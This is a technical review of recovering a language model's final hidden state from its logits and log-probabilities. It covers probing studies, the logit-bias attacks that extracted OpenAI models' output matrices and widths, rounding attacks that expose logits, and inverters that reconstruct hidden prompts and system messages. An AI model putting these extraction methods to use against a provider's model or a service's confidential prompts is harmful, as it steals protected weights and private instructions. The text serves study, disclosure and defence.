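A change that hardly affects the next token may still reveal something about the state. KL is a reasonable measure of whether the model will behave differently, but to find out whether the outputs show that h moved, one should compare the change in the full logits with the noise. In the random-direction example, the prediction changed by at most about 0.02 nats, but the 15% move in h is about 25 times the estimated error in a state recovered from bfloat16 logits.

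Researchers could test the "barely moved" claim by recording h, the centred logits and the KL in an open model for the same set of changes. They should also run the unchanged prompts several times to measure the noise. If the centred logits move well beyond the noise while the KL stays small, the choice of readout explains the finding. If the centred logits stay within the noise, the movement in h must lie in the weak directions of W.

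## How much of the hidden state survives in the top few log-probabilities?

The top 20 log-probabilities fix at most 20 dimensions of the final hidden state h, which usually has a few thousand, so h can change a lot while all 20 values stay the same. These values still carry some information about what the model has processed. Researchers at Apple predicted facts about a picture from the top 20 logits, but much less accurately than from the model's hidden states.

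### Counting dimensions

Suppose an observer knows the unembedding matrix W and sees k log-probabilities. As with the full list, subtracting one of them from each of the others cancels the shared constant and leaves k − 1 linear equations in h. Given these differences, the remaining value adds one nonlinear equation because it determines the total probability of the unlisted tokens.

Each of the top k log-probabilities gives one equation, and k equations can remove at most k dimensions. With d = 4,096 and k = 20, almost any hidden state h can therefore move in at least 4,076 independent directions without changing any of the 20 values. The final normalization removes about one more dimension. Full recovery would take 4,096 differences between log-probabilities, and the top 20 tokens supply 19.

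The hidden state in the toy model for "She poured the milk into the" has two coordinates, so two log-probabilities are enough to recover it. An observer who knows only that "cup" has a log-probability of −0.41 can't tell h = (2, 1) from h = (1, 2.08), or from any other point on a curve through both. If she also sees "glass" at −1.41, the difference of 1 gives h₂ = 1, and the log-probability of "cup" then gives h₁ = 2.

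The observer also knows that every unlisted token ranks below the listed ones, but this adds only inequalities. In the toy model, the order "cup", "glass", "bowl", "Tuesday" holds for every h with h₁ > h₂ > 0. This rules out most of the plane without fixing either coordinate. Godey and Artzi cite earlier work showing that some orders can never occur when the vocabulary is larger than the hidden width. In the toy model, only 10 of the 24 orders can occur, but each covers a wedge of the plane.

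With a vocabulary of 100,000, knowing the top 20 log-probabilities also gives 99,980 inequalities, because each remaining token can score no higher than the 20th. Most of these inequalities are loose, since a typical token scores far below the 20th.

The earlier example, in which h moves by 15% of its length in a random direction, shows how much freedom this leaves. We can keep the 20 listed values fixed by removing the part of the move that affects them, about 0.5% of its squared length, and making a small correction for the nonlinear equation. If a few dozen unlisted tokens are close enough to overtake the 20th, we can keep their logits fixed too by removing roughly another 1% of the squared length.

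The state still moves by almost the full 15%. An observer with all the logits would easily notice this, but the top 20 log-probabilities would not change. Real changes in h aren't random, though, and many of them probably affect the leading tokens.

### Why the softmax bottleneck doesn't help

The softmax bottleneck helps an observer who has the full logit vector, because about d of the logits determine the rest. If the bottleneck also made the top 20 values depend on each other, she might be able to learn more from them.

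Most of the hidden state does not survive in the top few log-probabilities. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) derives bounds showing that even a randomly initialized output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens, despite the limit on rank. Experiments on random and trained matrices support these bounds. The paper also derives upper bounds on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify.

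Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) prove in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that a suitable output matrix can represent every distribution that divides all the probability equally among k tokens, provided the hidden width is at least 2k. A width of 4,096 would allow k = 2,048, about a hundred times the number of tokens that many APIs return log-probabilities for.

To prove this, we treat each token's row of W as a point in d-dimensional space. For any k tokens, we need a direction u such that their rows all have the same dot product with u and every other row has a smaller one. If h points along u and is long enough, those k tokens get almost all the probability, in equal shares. To make the probabilities unequal, we can add a fixed vector to h that sets the differences between the k logits.

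The bound of 2k assumes that the matrix is ideal and that the network can produce exactly the right h. If h is slightly off, the width must be larger by a factor of about log(V/k), according to Zucchet and colleagues. For 20 tokens out of 100,000, that factor is 8.5, which raises the bound from 40 to 340. The true constant may be larger, but 340 is still far below 4,096.

These results mean that the top 20 values have almost no redundancy. If nearly any combination of 20 values is possible, an observer can't use W to correct an error in one of them or to work out the 21st from the first 20. This freedom lets a model give its likely tokens accurate probabilities, but it also makes those probabilities a poor guide to the rest of h.

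*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how much the bottleneck matters in practice. In its experiments, models trained better with a second output path that copies tokens from the preceding text, but byte-level models, whose hidden state is wider than their vocabulary of 257, did not improve. This suggests that the bottleneck does hurt models. The harm may come from how it restricts learning, as Godey and Artzi argue, rather than from which top probabilities a model can express, but the dimension count is the same either way.

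### Seeing only samples

Some services have returned less than 20 values. In 2023, *Language Model Inversion* (2023) described a well-known one that gave customers either sampled text or the top five log-probabilities. Five values would leave at least 4,091 of 4,096 dimensions free. (Outsiders can sometimes rebuild a longer list by sending many queries with adjusted logits.)

An observer with only sampled tokens can ask the same question many times and count how often each token comes up. In the toy model, "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.4%, so there is a 64% chance that it won't appear in 100 draws. After n draws, the relative error in an estimated probability p is about

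$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Estimating a probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 draws if the probability is 1%, and about 100 million if it is one in a million.

Sampling shows at most one new token per draw, and usually far fewer because the likely tokens keep coming up. Many services also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, so no number of samples would reveal them. A list of top log-probabilities includes tokens that sampling would miss. If the model gives its top token a probability of 99.9%, the 20th token may be extremely improbable, but the API still returns its log-probability.

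### Reading facts about a picture from the logits

The dimension count treats every h as possible. When a model answers many similar questions, its states probably vary in far fewer ways, so an observer might learn a good deal about them from a few numbers. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested this with three vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B.

In their main experiment, Fedzechkina and colleagues used 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten objects. The objects were cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. They asked each model to say in one word whether a particular object, such as a blue sphere, was in the picture. They recorded the hidden states at every layer and the logits for the first token of the reply.

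They then trained linear probes to predict facts about the scene from either the hidden states or some of the logits, and tested the probes on new scenes. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The "target" is the object in the question, and its position is one of nine squares in a grid. L is the number of layers, which is between 33 and 41 for the three models.

| What the probe receives | Target colour (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) | Target position (accuracy) |
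|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| 2 logits, "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 1.78 | 0.11 |
| L logits | 0.84 | 1.51 | 0.18 |
| 2L logits | 0.85 | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| 5L logits | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 15L logits | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Only the top 20 logits visible | 0.37–0.48 | 1.55–1.67 | 0.11–0.16 |

A few dozen logits reveal nearly as much about the target's colour as the best hidden layer does, but the logits for "Yes" and "No" alone reveal almost nothing. A researcher who changed an object's colour and looked only at those two logits could easily conclude that the model had barely encoded the change.

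Even image noise, which often changes the answer from "Yes" to "No", is only weakly predictable from the two logits. For Qwen, using them reduces the squared error in predicting the noise level from 1.00 to 0.78, while using L logits reduces it to 0.08. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the noise as highly predictable from two logits, which seems too strong for this model.

Extra logits stop helping with colour after the first few dozen, but they keep improving the count of other objects. A linear probe gives each logit it sees a weight c_t and adds them up. The result is

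$$\sum_t c_t\,\ell_t = \Big(\sum_t c_t w_t\Big)\cdot h,$$

so the probe can only use directions of h that it can build from the rows of those k tokens. Telling eight colours apart takes at most seven directions, and the first few dozen rows evidently capture them well enough. The direction that encodes the number of objects probably lies partly outside the span of those rows, so adding more tokens captures more of it.

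The colour result needs some caution because many questions named the target's colour, so the model could have taken it from the text instead of the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues checked this by separating attributes the question named from those it didn't. The probes did better on the named attributes, but they also predicted unnamed ones above chance from just the 10 to 13 logits for variants of "yes" and "no". The number of other objects and the target's position are cleaner tests, since no question mentioned them.

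The other two models show a similar pattern. With L logits, colour accuracy is 0.78 for LLaVA, compared with 0.81 from its best hidden layer, and 0.60 for Llama, compared with 0.78. In both models, the error in counting other objects falls from 1.78 with two logits to just under 0.9 with 15L logits.

Fedzechkina and colleagues also followed the scores of "Yes" and "No" through every layer, using a tuned lens, a trained tool that turns each layer's state into logits. This gives 2L numbers for a model with L layers, but it requires access to the model's internals. For Qwen, these numbers predicted colour with an accuracy of 0.62 and the number of other objects with an error of 1.13. The same quantity of final logits did better on colour (0.85) but worse on the number of objects (1.27), so the internal scores had no clear advantage.

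### A fixed set of tokens and the top 20

Accuracy for colour falls from above 0.8 with L logits to between 0.37 and 0.48 with only the top 20. The drop is this large, even though L is only about twice 20, because the probes with L logits received logits for the same tokens for every picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues chose the tokens whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data, then recorded those tokens' logits every time, however low they ranked.

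An API returns whichever 20 tokens rank highest for the current reply. Suppose a token ranks 15th for one picture, with a logit of 9, and 300th for another, with a logit of 3. A probe that uses a fixed set of tokens, including this one, receives both logits, but an API customer receives only the 9 and learns that the other is below the lowest value on the list.

To simulate the API, Fedzechkina and colleagues kept the fixed set but replaced every logit outside the current top 20 with the smallest visible one. The probe's accuracy for colour was 0.37 when it tracked L tokens and 0.48 when it tracked 5L or 15L. The observer still saw only 20 values at a time, but a longer list included more of the tokens that reached the top 20 for some pictures. Which tokens appear also carries information, and the probe could pick up some of it from the replaced values.

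The loss is greater in Fedzechkina and colleagues' experiment with ordinary photographs. They asked the model about one kind of object and tested whether a probe could tell if the photo also contained a person. For Qwen, the probe reached an accuracy of 0.94 from the best hidden layer and 0.92 from a fixed set of 13L logits. With only the top 20 logits visible, it reached 0.58 at best, where chance is 0.50. The paper concludes that real APIs expose enough to recover leaked information. Its results support this for colour, but the top 20 give only a faint signal about whether a person is present.

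A better method might recover more of the hidden state from the same 20 values. A linear probe that fills in missing values is a crude way to use a list whose tokens keep changing, and it ignores the tokens' rows of W, which an observer with W would know. Most APIs also return log-probabilities instead of the logits used in the experiment, which leaves the observer with one more unknown, the constant shared by all the tokens.

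The top-20 list changes between prompts, which also limits an outsider who doesn't know W. The factoring method for secret weights needs the same tokens in every output, but two prompts may share few or none of their top 20.

### What the probes leave untested

Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test a probe on the full logit vector. Their largest set, 15L, contains roughly 500 to 600 tokens. In counting objects, the error was 0.84 from the 15L logits and 0.60 from the hidden states. The tokens left out of 15L might account for this remaining gap, since a probe on the full vector could in principle match one on h.

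But some of that gap may arise before W is applied. The hidden-state figures come from whichever layer worked best, usually one in the middle of the network, and information can be lost between that layer and h. Fedzechkina and colleagues say that the last layer typically does about as well as the best one, which suggests that this loss is small. Comparing the full logits with h itself would show how much of the gap is due to W.

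They also suggest that an attacker without log-probabilities could recover the leaked information by asking the same question repeatedly, but they didn't test this. For a yes-or-no question, this would take many draws if the informative tokens are improbable. If a token has a probability of one in 100,000, for example, estimating that probability to within 10% would take about ten million draws for each picture. With log-probabilities, the attack needs far fewer queries. The probes improved little after about 5,000 training queries, and some were better than chance after only 100, even with just the top 20 log-probabilities visible.

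Even a perfect probe for colour would not come close to reconstructing h. Identifying one of eight colours takes three bits, while h has thousands of coordinates. Two states could agree on the colour, the position and the number of other objects and still be far apart. To train the probe, the attacker must also choose a fact to look for in advance and collect examples with known answers. Someone who has recovered h can use it later to investigate other questions.

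## What has been recovered from models behind an API?

In 2024, researchers extracted the unembedding matrices of two small OpenAI models, up to an unknown linear map, and found the hidden widths of three more. OpenAI's API returned only a few log-probabilities per prediction, but it also let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens, which the researchers used to recover the remaining log-probabilities. The same outputs would have given each final hidden state h up to a linear map, but nobody seems to have published hidden states from a commercial model. OpenAI and Google have since made this kind of extraction harder.

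### How token biases reveal a full vector

A logit bias is a number that an API customer can add to a token's logit before the softmax. Developers use biases to block unwanted words or keep an answer in a fixed format. A large enough bias also brings an improbable token into the short list of log-probabilities that the API returns.

Suppose an API for the toy model shows only the top two tokens and their log-probabilities. After "She poured the milk into the", these tokens are normally "cup" and "glass". If the customer adds 10 to the logit of "Tuesday", the top two become "Tuesday" at −0.01 and "cup" at −5.01. Log-softmax subtracts the same constant from both logits, so the logit of "Tuesday" is now 5 above that of "cup". Without the added 10 it would be 5 below, which matches the true logits of −2 for "Tuesday" and 3 for "cup".

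Doing this for every token gives all the logits relative to "cup", which is as much information as a full log-probability vector contains. An API that lists k tokens gives k − 1 new values per call, because one of the k must be the comparison token. For k = 5 and a vocabulary of 100,000, Finlayson and colleagues count 25,000 calls per vector. Finding the image of a model of width 4,096 takes 4,096 vectors, or about 102 million calls, which they priced at $512.

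OpenAI's API made this harder by returning slightly different outputs for the same query. Finlayson and colleagues told these outputs apart by the difference between the log-probabilities of two tokens they had left unbiased. Assuming four different outputs per query, they raised their estimates to 133,000 calls per vector and a cost of $2,724 for the image.

Once the customer knows the image, getting the full output for each new prompt takes far fewer API calls. Every output is a weighted sum of d known vectors, so about 4,096 observed values are enough to find the weights and calculate the other 96,000 or so. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 800 calls, compared with 20,000 for their fastest method without the image. One person could also find the image and publish it for others.

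### OpenAI's models in 2024

With OpenAI's permission, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* tested the method on five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
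| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo versions. It had already deprecated the other three models, so disclosing their widths did little harm. The abstract's figure of under $2,000 for extracting gpt-3.5-turbo's matrix is the estimate for the cheaper of the two versions.

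The researchers extracted the matrix only for ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the other models. After fitting the unknown linear map, they compared the result with the real weights and found root-mean-square errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for ada and 7 × 10⁻⁴ for babbage, close to those for the open GPT-2 models. This comparison is strong evidence that the method works on a commercial service.

The outputs also showed that ada and babbage used LayerNorm. The researchers could not test the gpt-3.5-turbo models for this because they had already deleted the data from those models for security reasons. They saw no obvious way to extend the extraction to earlier layers, which are nonlinear, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer.

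### How wide was gpt-3.5-turbo?

Finlayson and colleagues guess that gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of 4,096. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version, 0125, and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The same method had given the exact width on smaller open models.

The result suggests a width of about 4,600. But model widths are traditionally powers of two, and Finlayson and colleagues argue that errors in the outputs would make the width look too large. A faulty output can fall outside the image and add a dimension to the estimate. With 504 faulty outputs, a model of width 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600.

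For this explanation to account for the observed range, between 504 and 554 outputs, or about 9% of the total, would have to be faulty in different ways. Errors along a single direction would add only one dimension. Such varied errors could have happened if the procedure sometimes combined values from different versions of an output. But Finlayson and colleagues did not identify any faulty outputs. They offered the figure of 504 as an illustration.

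The argument from powers of two is weaker, because Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. All three widths are multiples of 128, and so is 4,608, which lies inside the observed range.

Collecting more outputs could have helped show whether the true width is 4,096 or 4,608. With 12,000 outputs, the drop would move to about 5,100 if the width were 4,096 and the error rate stayed the same, but it would hardly move if the width were 4,608 and errors were rare. Finlayson and colleagues don't report such a test, so 4,096 is plausible but unconfirmed. Their suggestion that the model has about 7 billion active parameters also depends on a width of 4,096, because they based it on other models of that width.

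### What anyone has published about the hidden states

Factoring a stack of outputs gives hidden states as well as weights, so both teams could have computed a version of h for every prompt they used. But for the commercial models, they reported only the models' properties, such as width, and nothing about individual hidden states.

An observer can recover h up to a linear map from the log-probabilities of d + 1 suitable tokens, as long as she uses the same tokens for every prompt. She doesn't need to reconstruct the full vector. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses this fact to compress a model's outputs.

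*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that an outsider could use the recovered states to detect a narrow nonlinear layer before the unembedding. Such a layer produces the hidden states from fewer than d numbers, but the states can still span d dimensions, just as points on a circle span two dimensions even though the angle alone identifies each point. Singular values measure only the span, so the outsider would instead measure the dimension of the curved surface on which the states lie.

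In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) copied distilGPT-2, an open model with 81 million parameters. They factored its logits to obtain an output matrix, kept that matrix fixed, and trained the other layers of a new model to imitate the original's predictions. They report that the copy reproduced 97.6% of the original's "hidden-state geometry", meaning that the two models' hidden states had a cosine similarity of 97.6%. This figure measures how closely the new model imitated the original, not how accurately the original's hidden states were recovered from its outputs.

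The figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of imitation. Copies with four to eight layers scored between 0.973 and 0.977. The KL divergence between the original's predictions and those of the six-layer copy was 15.66. If that is in nats per prediction, it is larger than any median change Bell found, including those measured after discarding nearly all of a middle-layer state. States can also have a high cosine similarity because they share a large common component, and Gharami and colleagues give no comparison with states from unrelated texts. They also don't explain how they put the two models' states into the same coordinates, although an unknown linear map would change the angles between them.

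The method also assumes that the API returns at least d + 1 unrounded logits. For a model of width 4,096, that is about 200 times as many values as a top-20 list provides.

### Defences and their costs

After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* discusses several possible defences, most of which make the service less useful or harder to run.

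| Defence | Effect on extraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit biases | Blocks the attacks in the paper | Customers lose a way to control the output |
| Replace biases with a list of banned tokens | Blocks the attacks in the paper | Customers can ban a token but not adjust its score |
| Forbid biases and log-probabilities in the same request | Makes it about 10 times more expensive | Customers cannot combine the two features |
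| Limit the number of biased queries per prompt | Leaves the observer with too few values | The provider must track queries across all users, which raises privacy problems |
| Add noise to the logits | Can prevent it if there is enough noise | Predictions may become less useful |
| Add a nonlinear layer after the hidden state | Removes the low-dimensional image | The extra layer is very large |

Withholding log-probabilities slows the extraction but doesn't stop it. A customer can learn the gap between two logits by finding the logit bias at which the chosen token changes. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 800,000 calls per full vector, or eight per token. Once the customer knows the model's image (the set of logit vectors it can produce), she needs only about as many values as the hidden state has dimensions. For a width of 4,096, that would take roughly 33,000 calls.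 In 2024, the researchers knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API that doesn't let customers set logit biases.

Another proposal is to disguise the width by adding columns to W and random numbers to the hidden state, keeping their effect too small to matter for the predictions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* uses this to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768. The disguise would protect the width better than the hidden state, because the real coordinates would still be present in the outputs and a linear classifier could learn to ignore the random ones.

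A model's image is the subspace that contains its logit vectors. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that providers keep allowing the API access needed to extract it, because customers can use the image to check what they are paying for. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the image doesn't, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the image changes too, the provider has probably retrained the output layer as well.

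A provider might instead return a longer list of tokens without any scores. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) argues that, under some statistical assumptions about the model, enough complete rankings would reveal the hidden width d and approximately recover the image. The paper suggests limiting each list to d tokens, which would still let customers identify the model. For Olmo 3 8B, a list of that length (4,096 tokens) was not enough to reconstruct the output matrix well.

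### How rounding can expose the shared constant

Chen and Gong showed in October 2026 that rounding can expose the shared constant that log-probabilities hide, even if the API returns only the chosen token.

For example, the logit pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) give identical probabilities, and in exact arithmetic the same biases would always produce the same top token. But 32-bit floating-point numbers are twice as far apart just above 32 as just below it. If biases bring the logits close to 32, the sums can round differently for the two pairs and produce different top tokens. By comparing the top tokens for different biases, an outsider can work out one of the original logits. That logit and the differences between logits give the whole logit vector.

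Chen and Gong tested this on 11 open models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters. Using saved logits, they recovered an original logit for 632 of 704 inputs, and every answer that passed their checks was correct. They also ran Qwen3-0.6B through vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs for serving models. The method succeeded on all 128 inputs in each program and took about 119 requests per input on average.

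Chen and Gong also extracted the full output matrix of a tiny model (width 64, vocabulary 512) up to a linear map, including the part shared by every row, which ordinary probabilities don't reveal. This took about 14,300 token choices per input, less than 2% of which were used to find the shared constant.

The method works only if the model always chooses the highest-scoring token and its logits stay the same between queries. The outsider must also know how the service does its arithmetic and roughly how large the logits are. In a test with two small models, changing the number of prompts processed together slightly altered some logits. Chen and Gong did not test any commercial service, so nobody knows how many are vulnerable.

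For most models, an observer would learn little more about h from the constant, because the log-probabilities already determine h. But in the second toy model, the first coordinate of h adds the same amount to every logit. The softmax discards that coordinate, and an observer could recover it from the constant.

The proposed fix is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding any biases. In one experiment, this removed all 2,578 differences that had revealed the constant. It also left the chosen token unchanged in 9,216 trials with random biases. But when Chen and Gong set biases to produce near-ties, the fix changed the chosen token in 369 of 3,168 trials.

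### What APIs offer now

OpenAI's reasoning models appear to return no log-probabilities. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, says only that supported parameters can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says this has been the case since o1-preview was released. These forum posts are customers' reports, mostly about the GPT-5 series, so they don't establish what every current model allows.

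OpenAI appears to have offered logit biases without log-probabilities in gpt-5-chat-latest, a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering. Code that a user posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* sets logit biases for this model but marks log-probabilities as unavailable. An outsider with that kind of access would have to infer scores from the chosen tokens. So the Apple researchers' statement that many frontier APIs expose the top 20 log-probabilities doesn't seem to apply to these OpenAI models.

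Other services still offer both features. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for AI developers, documents an API with request fields for logit biases, log-probabilities and the number of top tokens to return. Some models may not accept all of these settings, or may not let a customer combine them. If a service allows the combination for a model with published weights, a customer could download W and use it with the API's outputs to compute h, rather than only a linear map of h.

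## What does the recovered state tell, and what stays hidden?

The final hidden state h holds much more than the next token. A trained program can reproduce about a quarter of short prompts word for word from the log-probabilities of one prediction, which determine h up to a linear map. But h reveals almost nothing about the state's magnitude before normalization. It also doesn't include the states at earlier layers or other positions, which can hold information about later text that the next-token prediction lacks.

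### Recovering a prompt from one prediction

Many services put hidden instructions in front of a customer's text. Morris, Zhao and colleagues were the first to recover such prompts from next-token probabilities, in *Language Model Inversion*.

Morris and colleagues first tested how much a prediction still depends on words far back in the text. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's predictions for the two versions at later and later positions. They measured the KL divergence between the two distributions and counted the bits that differed when both were stored in a 16-bit format. Far from the replaced word, the KL faded towards zero, but many of the bits still differed. They conclude that much of the information about the earlier word remains in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which barely affect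 KL.

This experiment is directly relevant to the claim that token readouts barely change, because it applies a KL measure and a full-vocabulary measure to the same changes. The two measures give different results, as we would expect if the choice of readout explains the finding. But counting bits is crude, because a change of one rounding step can flip a bit. The count shows that the two outputs still differ, but not by how much. Morris and colleagues also did not measure h.

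To test whether the remaining information was usable, they trained a second language model, called an inverter, to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities. The target model, Llama 2 7B, produces 32,000 log-probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. They split these into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers and fed the pieces to the inverter in place of words. They trained the inverter on about two million prompts of up to 64 tokens.

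On new prompts from the same collection, the inverter reproduced 27% exactly for the base model and 23% for the chat version. It did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, reproducing about 8 to 10% for code and 6% for conversations. Many of its failures were close to the original prompt. For example, it turned a question about John Steinbeck and the Nobel Prize into one about J.D. Salinger and the Pulitzer Prize.

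One exact recovery was of a question about whether "They was playing soccer in the park" is grammatically acceptable. The model only had to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so the chosen token could not have identified the sentence, but the rest of the probabilities did.

Morris and colleagues also tested which probabilities the inverter needs by replacing some of them with an average. Reconstruction was poor until they restored almost the whole distribution, even though about 4,100 suitable log-probabilities determine h for a model of width 4,096. This is probably because an inverter trained on complete lists works badly when values are missing.

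### Using several predictions

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues support that explanation in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They trained an inverter on the log-probabilities of a fixed set of about 4,200 tokens. Using the first 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary worked less well, probably because some of their rows in W are nearly linearly dependent, so they picked the tokens at random and added 100 extra.

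With one of these short vectors, the inverter recovered 24% of the chat model's prompts exactly. The earlier method recovered 17% from all 32,000 log-probabilities, or 23% in a version tuned for the chat model. So discarding seven-eighths of the log-probabilities did not visibly reduce exact recovery.

The compression also made it practical to use many predictions from each prompt. As a model answers a prompt, it computes a new h before each token. Nazir and colleagues recorded a short vector at every step and gave the whole sequence to the inverter. For two million prompts with 16 steps each, the short vectors took over 500 gigabytes, and full ones would have taken nearly eight times as much.

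The table gives the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly.

| What the inverter received | Prompts like those in training | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | 21.1 | 16.9 |
| 1 full vector (tuned version) | 23.4 | 8.2 |
| 1 short vector | 24.3 | 3.2 |
| 16 short vectors | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| 32 short vectors | 47.0 | 59.6 |
| 64 short vectors, after training on 32 | 51.1 | 60.5 |

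Nazir and colleagues report that their method exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as the best earlier method. The largest relative gain was on code prompts, from 17% to 60%, though the earlier method in that comparison used only the model's text.

Extra steps help partly because the model's answer reveals some of the prompt. Base models often repeat their prompt word for word, and chat models paraphrase it. In one example, the inverter could recover "afraid" once the model had generated "fear". It also recovered "felt" after the model had generated only "have", so repetition doesn't explain the whole gain. But the 60% figure doesn't measure how much information any single state holds.

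The 24% from one vector is better evidence for that, because a vector for a single prediction, made before the model has generated any text, can identify a whole sentence. A few likely tokens depend on only a few directions of h, so traces of the prompt can probably survive in the other directions without harming the prediction. The figure for code prompts is only 3%, however, so an inverter must be trained on similar prompts to use those traces.

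System messages, the standing instructions a service gives its model, were also harder to recover. On two collections of them, the inverter scored 38 and 34 out of 100 for overlap with the true words, compared with 89 for ordinary prompts. Training it further on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44.

An inverter doesn't transfer well to other models either. Nazir and colleagues adapted theirs to Mistral 7B by solving for the Llama 2 hidden state that would best reproduce Mistral's scores on the tokens both vocabularies share. The overlap score was 38, compared with 84 on the model the inverter was trained with. A method that uses only text scored 61. The inverter seems to depend on how one model encodes its prompts.

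### A unique state can still be hard to decode

In theory, h could identify every prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different final states at the last position.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. The parts of a standard transformer are all real-analytic, a special kind of smooth function, so this distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set, as a curve is thin within a plane. One can easily construct weights that give the two prompts different states, so the distance can't be zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore give the prompts different states with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that no finite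 number of steps of gradient descent, the usual training method, will move the weights onto the thin set.

A search across 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models found no two with the same state. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states was 0.62 apart.

It might be possible to tell even that pair apart after rounding the logits. The earlier rough calculation for bfloat16 logits gave an error of 0.006 in each coordinate of h. If two final hidden states are 0.62 apart, that distance is about a hundred times the error along the line between them, unless the states differ mainly in the weak directions of W.

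However, the theorem assumes exact real numbers, and on a computer it can't hold for every long prompt. A state with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token carries about 17 bits, so there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than states. Some of these prompts must share a state, although nearly all prompts of that length are random tokens that nobody would write.

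A proof that each prompt has its own state doesn't provide a way to find the prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, too many to try one by one. Similarly, a good hash function, which turns a file into a short code, gives different codes for any two files people are likely to compare, but nobody can recover the file from the code. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

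Nikolaou and colleagues have a fast algorithm, SIPIT, for recovering prompts, but it uses the hidden states at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one produces a matching state. It keeps that token and does the same for the second position, and so on. For 20 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking an average of 28 seconds each.

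An observer with one logit vector has h at only one position. Nikolaou and colleagues say that designing an efficient algorithm to reconstruct the prompt from that state alone is "nontrivial and left to future work". Bell says SIPIT reconstructs a prompt from the last token's state alone, but the published algorithm doesn't do that.

If a service returned full logits for every position of a hidden prompt, an observer with the weights could recover h at each position and run SIPIT on them to reconstruct the prompt. The algorithm still works if each recovered state is off by less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

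### What normalization removes

The normalization just before W discards part of the pre-normalization state, and W can't restore it. RMSNorm removes the state's length, and LayerNorm removes the average of the coordinates as well. The table shows the effect on three small vectors, without the fixed gains and biases.

| Pre-normalization state | After RMSNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 6) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |
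| (2, 4, 12) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |
| (11, 12, 16) | (0.83, 0.91, 1.21) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |

Doubling the vector changes neither result. Adding 10 to every coordinate changes the result of RMSNorm but not that of LayerNorm.

This affects studies that measure how far the state moves before the final normalization. If an intervention doubles the length of the pre-normalization state without changing its direction, the state moves by 100% of its original length, but h and all the logits stay almost exactly the same. Reading more of the vocabulary would not reveal this change. Cosine similarity avoids the problem because it ignores length.

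In real models, the small constant ε that the layer adds before dividing leaves a faint trace of the length. For a pre-normalization state x, RMSNorm without its gains gives a vector u with length

$$\|u\| = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1 + d\varepsilon/\|x\|^2}} \approx \sqrt{d}\left(1 - \frac{d\varepsilon}{2\|x\|^2}\right).$$

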